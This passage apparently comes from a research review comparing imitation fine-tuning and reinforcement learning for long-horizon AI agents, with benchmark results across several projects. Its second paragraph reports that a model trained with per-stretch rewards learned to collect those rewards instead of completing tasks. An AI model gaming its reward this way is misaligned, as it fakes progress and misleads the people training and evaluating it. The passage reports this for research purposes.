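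They chose this order because the base model solved too few tasks to learn from a reward of 1 or 0. Given four attempts per task, it completed only 16.8% of tasks at least once. For RL, they instead set the reward to the fraction of criteria that the finished work met. Attempts that met fewer than half of the criteria could earn a minimum reward of up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. With this rule, 82.7% of tasks gave some reward.

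The minimum also means that an attempt that meets 10% of the criteria can earn the same reward, 0.40, as one that meets 35%. An earlier version gave rewards for stretches of an attempt, but the model learned to collect those rewards instead of completing the task, so Mehta and colleagues dropped it.

| Test | Base | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 40 similar tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
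| Toolathlon (work with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gains extended to software tasks that were absent from training, but the study reports no score after SFT alone, so RL's contribution is unclear. Two more passes of RL over the same tasks lowered performance, probably because the model overfit the small set of tasks.

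### How the gap changes with length

As tasks get longer, SFT's share of the total gain should shrink if drift is the main problem and grow if the weaker final reward is. Each share below compares a model after SFT or filtered fine-tuning with the same model after further RL.

| Project | Source of the examples | Typical length | Share from imitation or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents at Nebius | the model's own successes | dozens of turns | about a third |
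| SWE-Master | two stronger models | 20–60 turns | 93–94% |
| T1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | rejection sampling | dozens of turns, with some attempts in the hundreds | 28% |
| KLong, PaperBench | a stronger model | hundreds of turns | 72% |

These figures show no clear trend with task length. The two projects that copied attempts by stronger models have the largest shares, at both dozens and hundreds of turns, which suggests that the source of the examples matters more than length. But the projects differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and KLong's starting model had already gone through general SFT.

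T1 allows a closer comparison because it evaluates the same three versions of one model on several tests. SFT's share was 28% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 52% on the long-horizon test, so RL's advantage didn't grow with task length in T1. But the long-horizon test gives partial credit, so an SFT model can score without solving a task. Choosing the best checkpoint on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also favors RL on that test.

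None of these projects varies length alone on real tasks. The crafting experiments come closest because they keep the game, starting models and reward the same while changing the number of steps. But their longer tasks also use more recipes and require deeper plans, so difficulty rises with length, and no task needs more than 20 steps.
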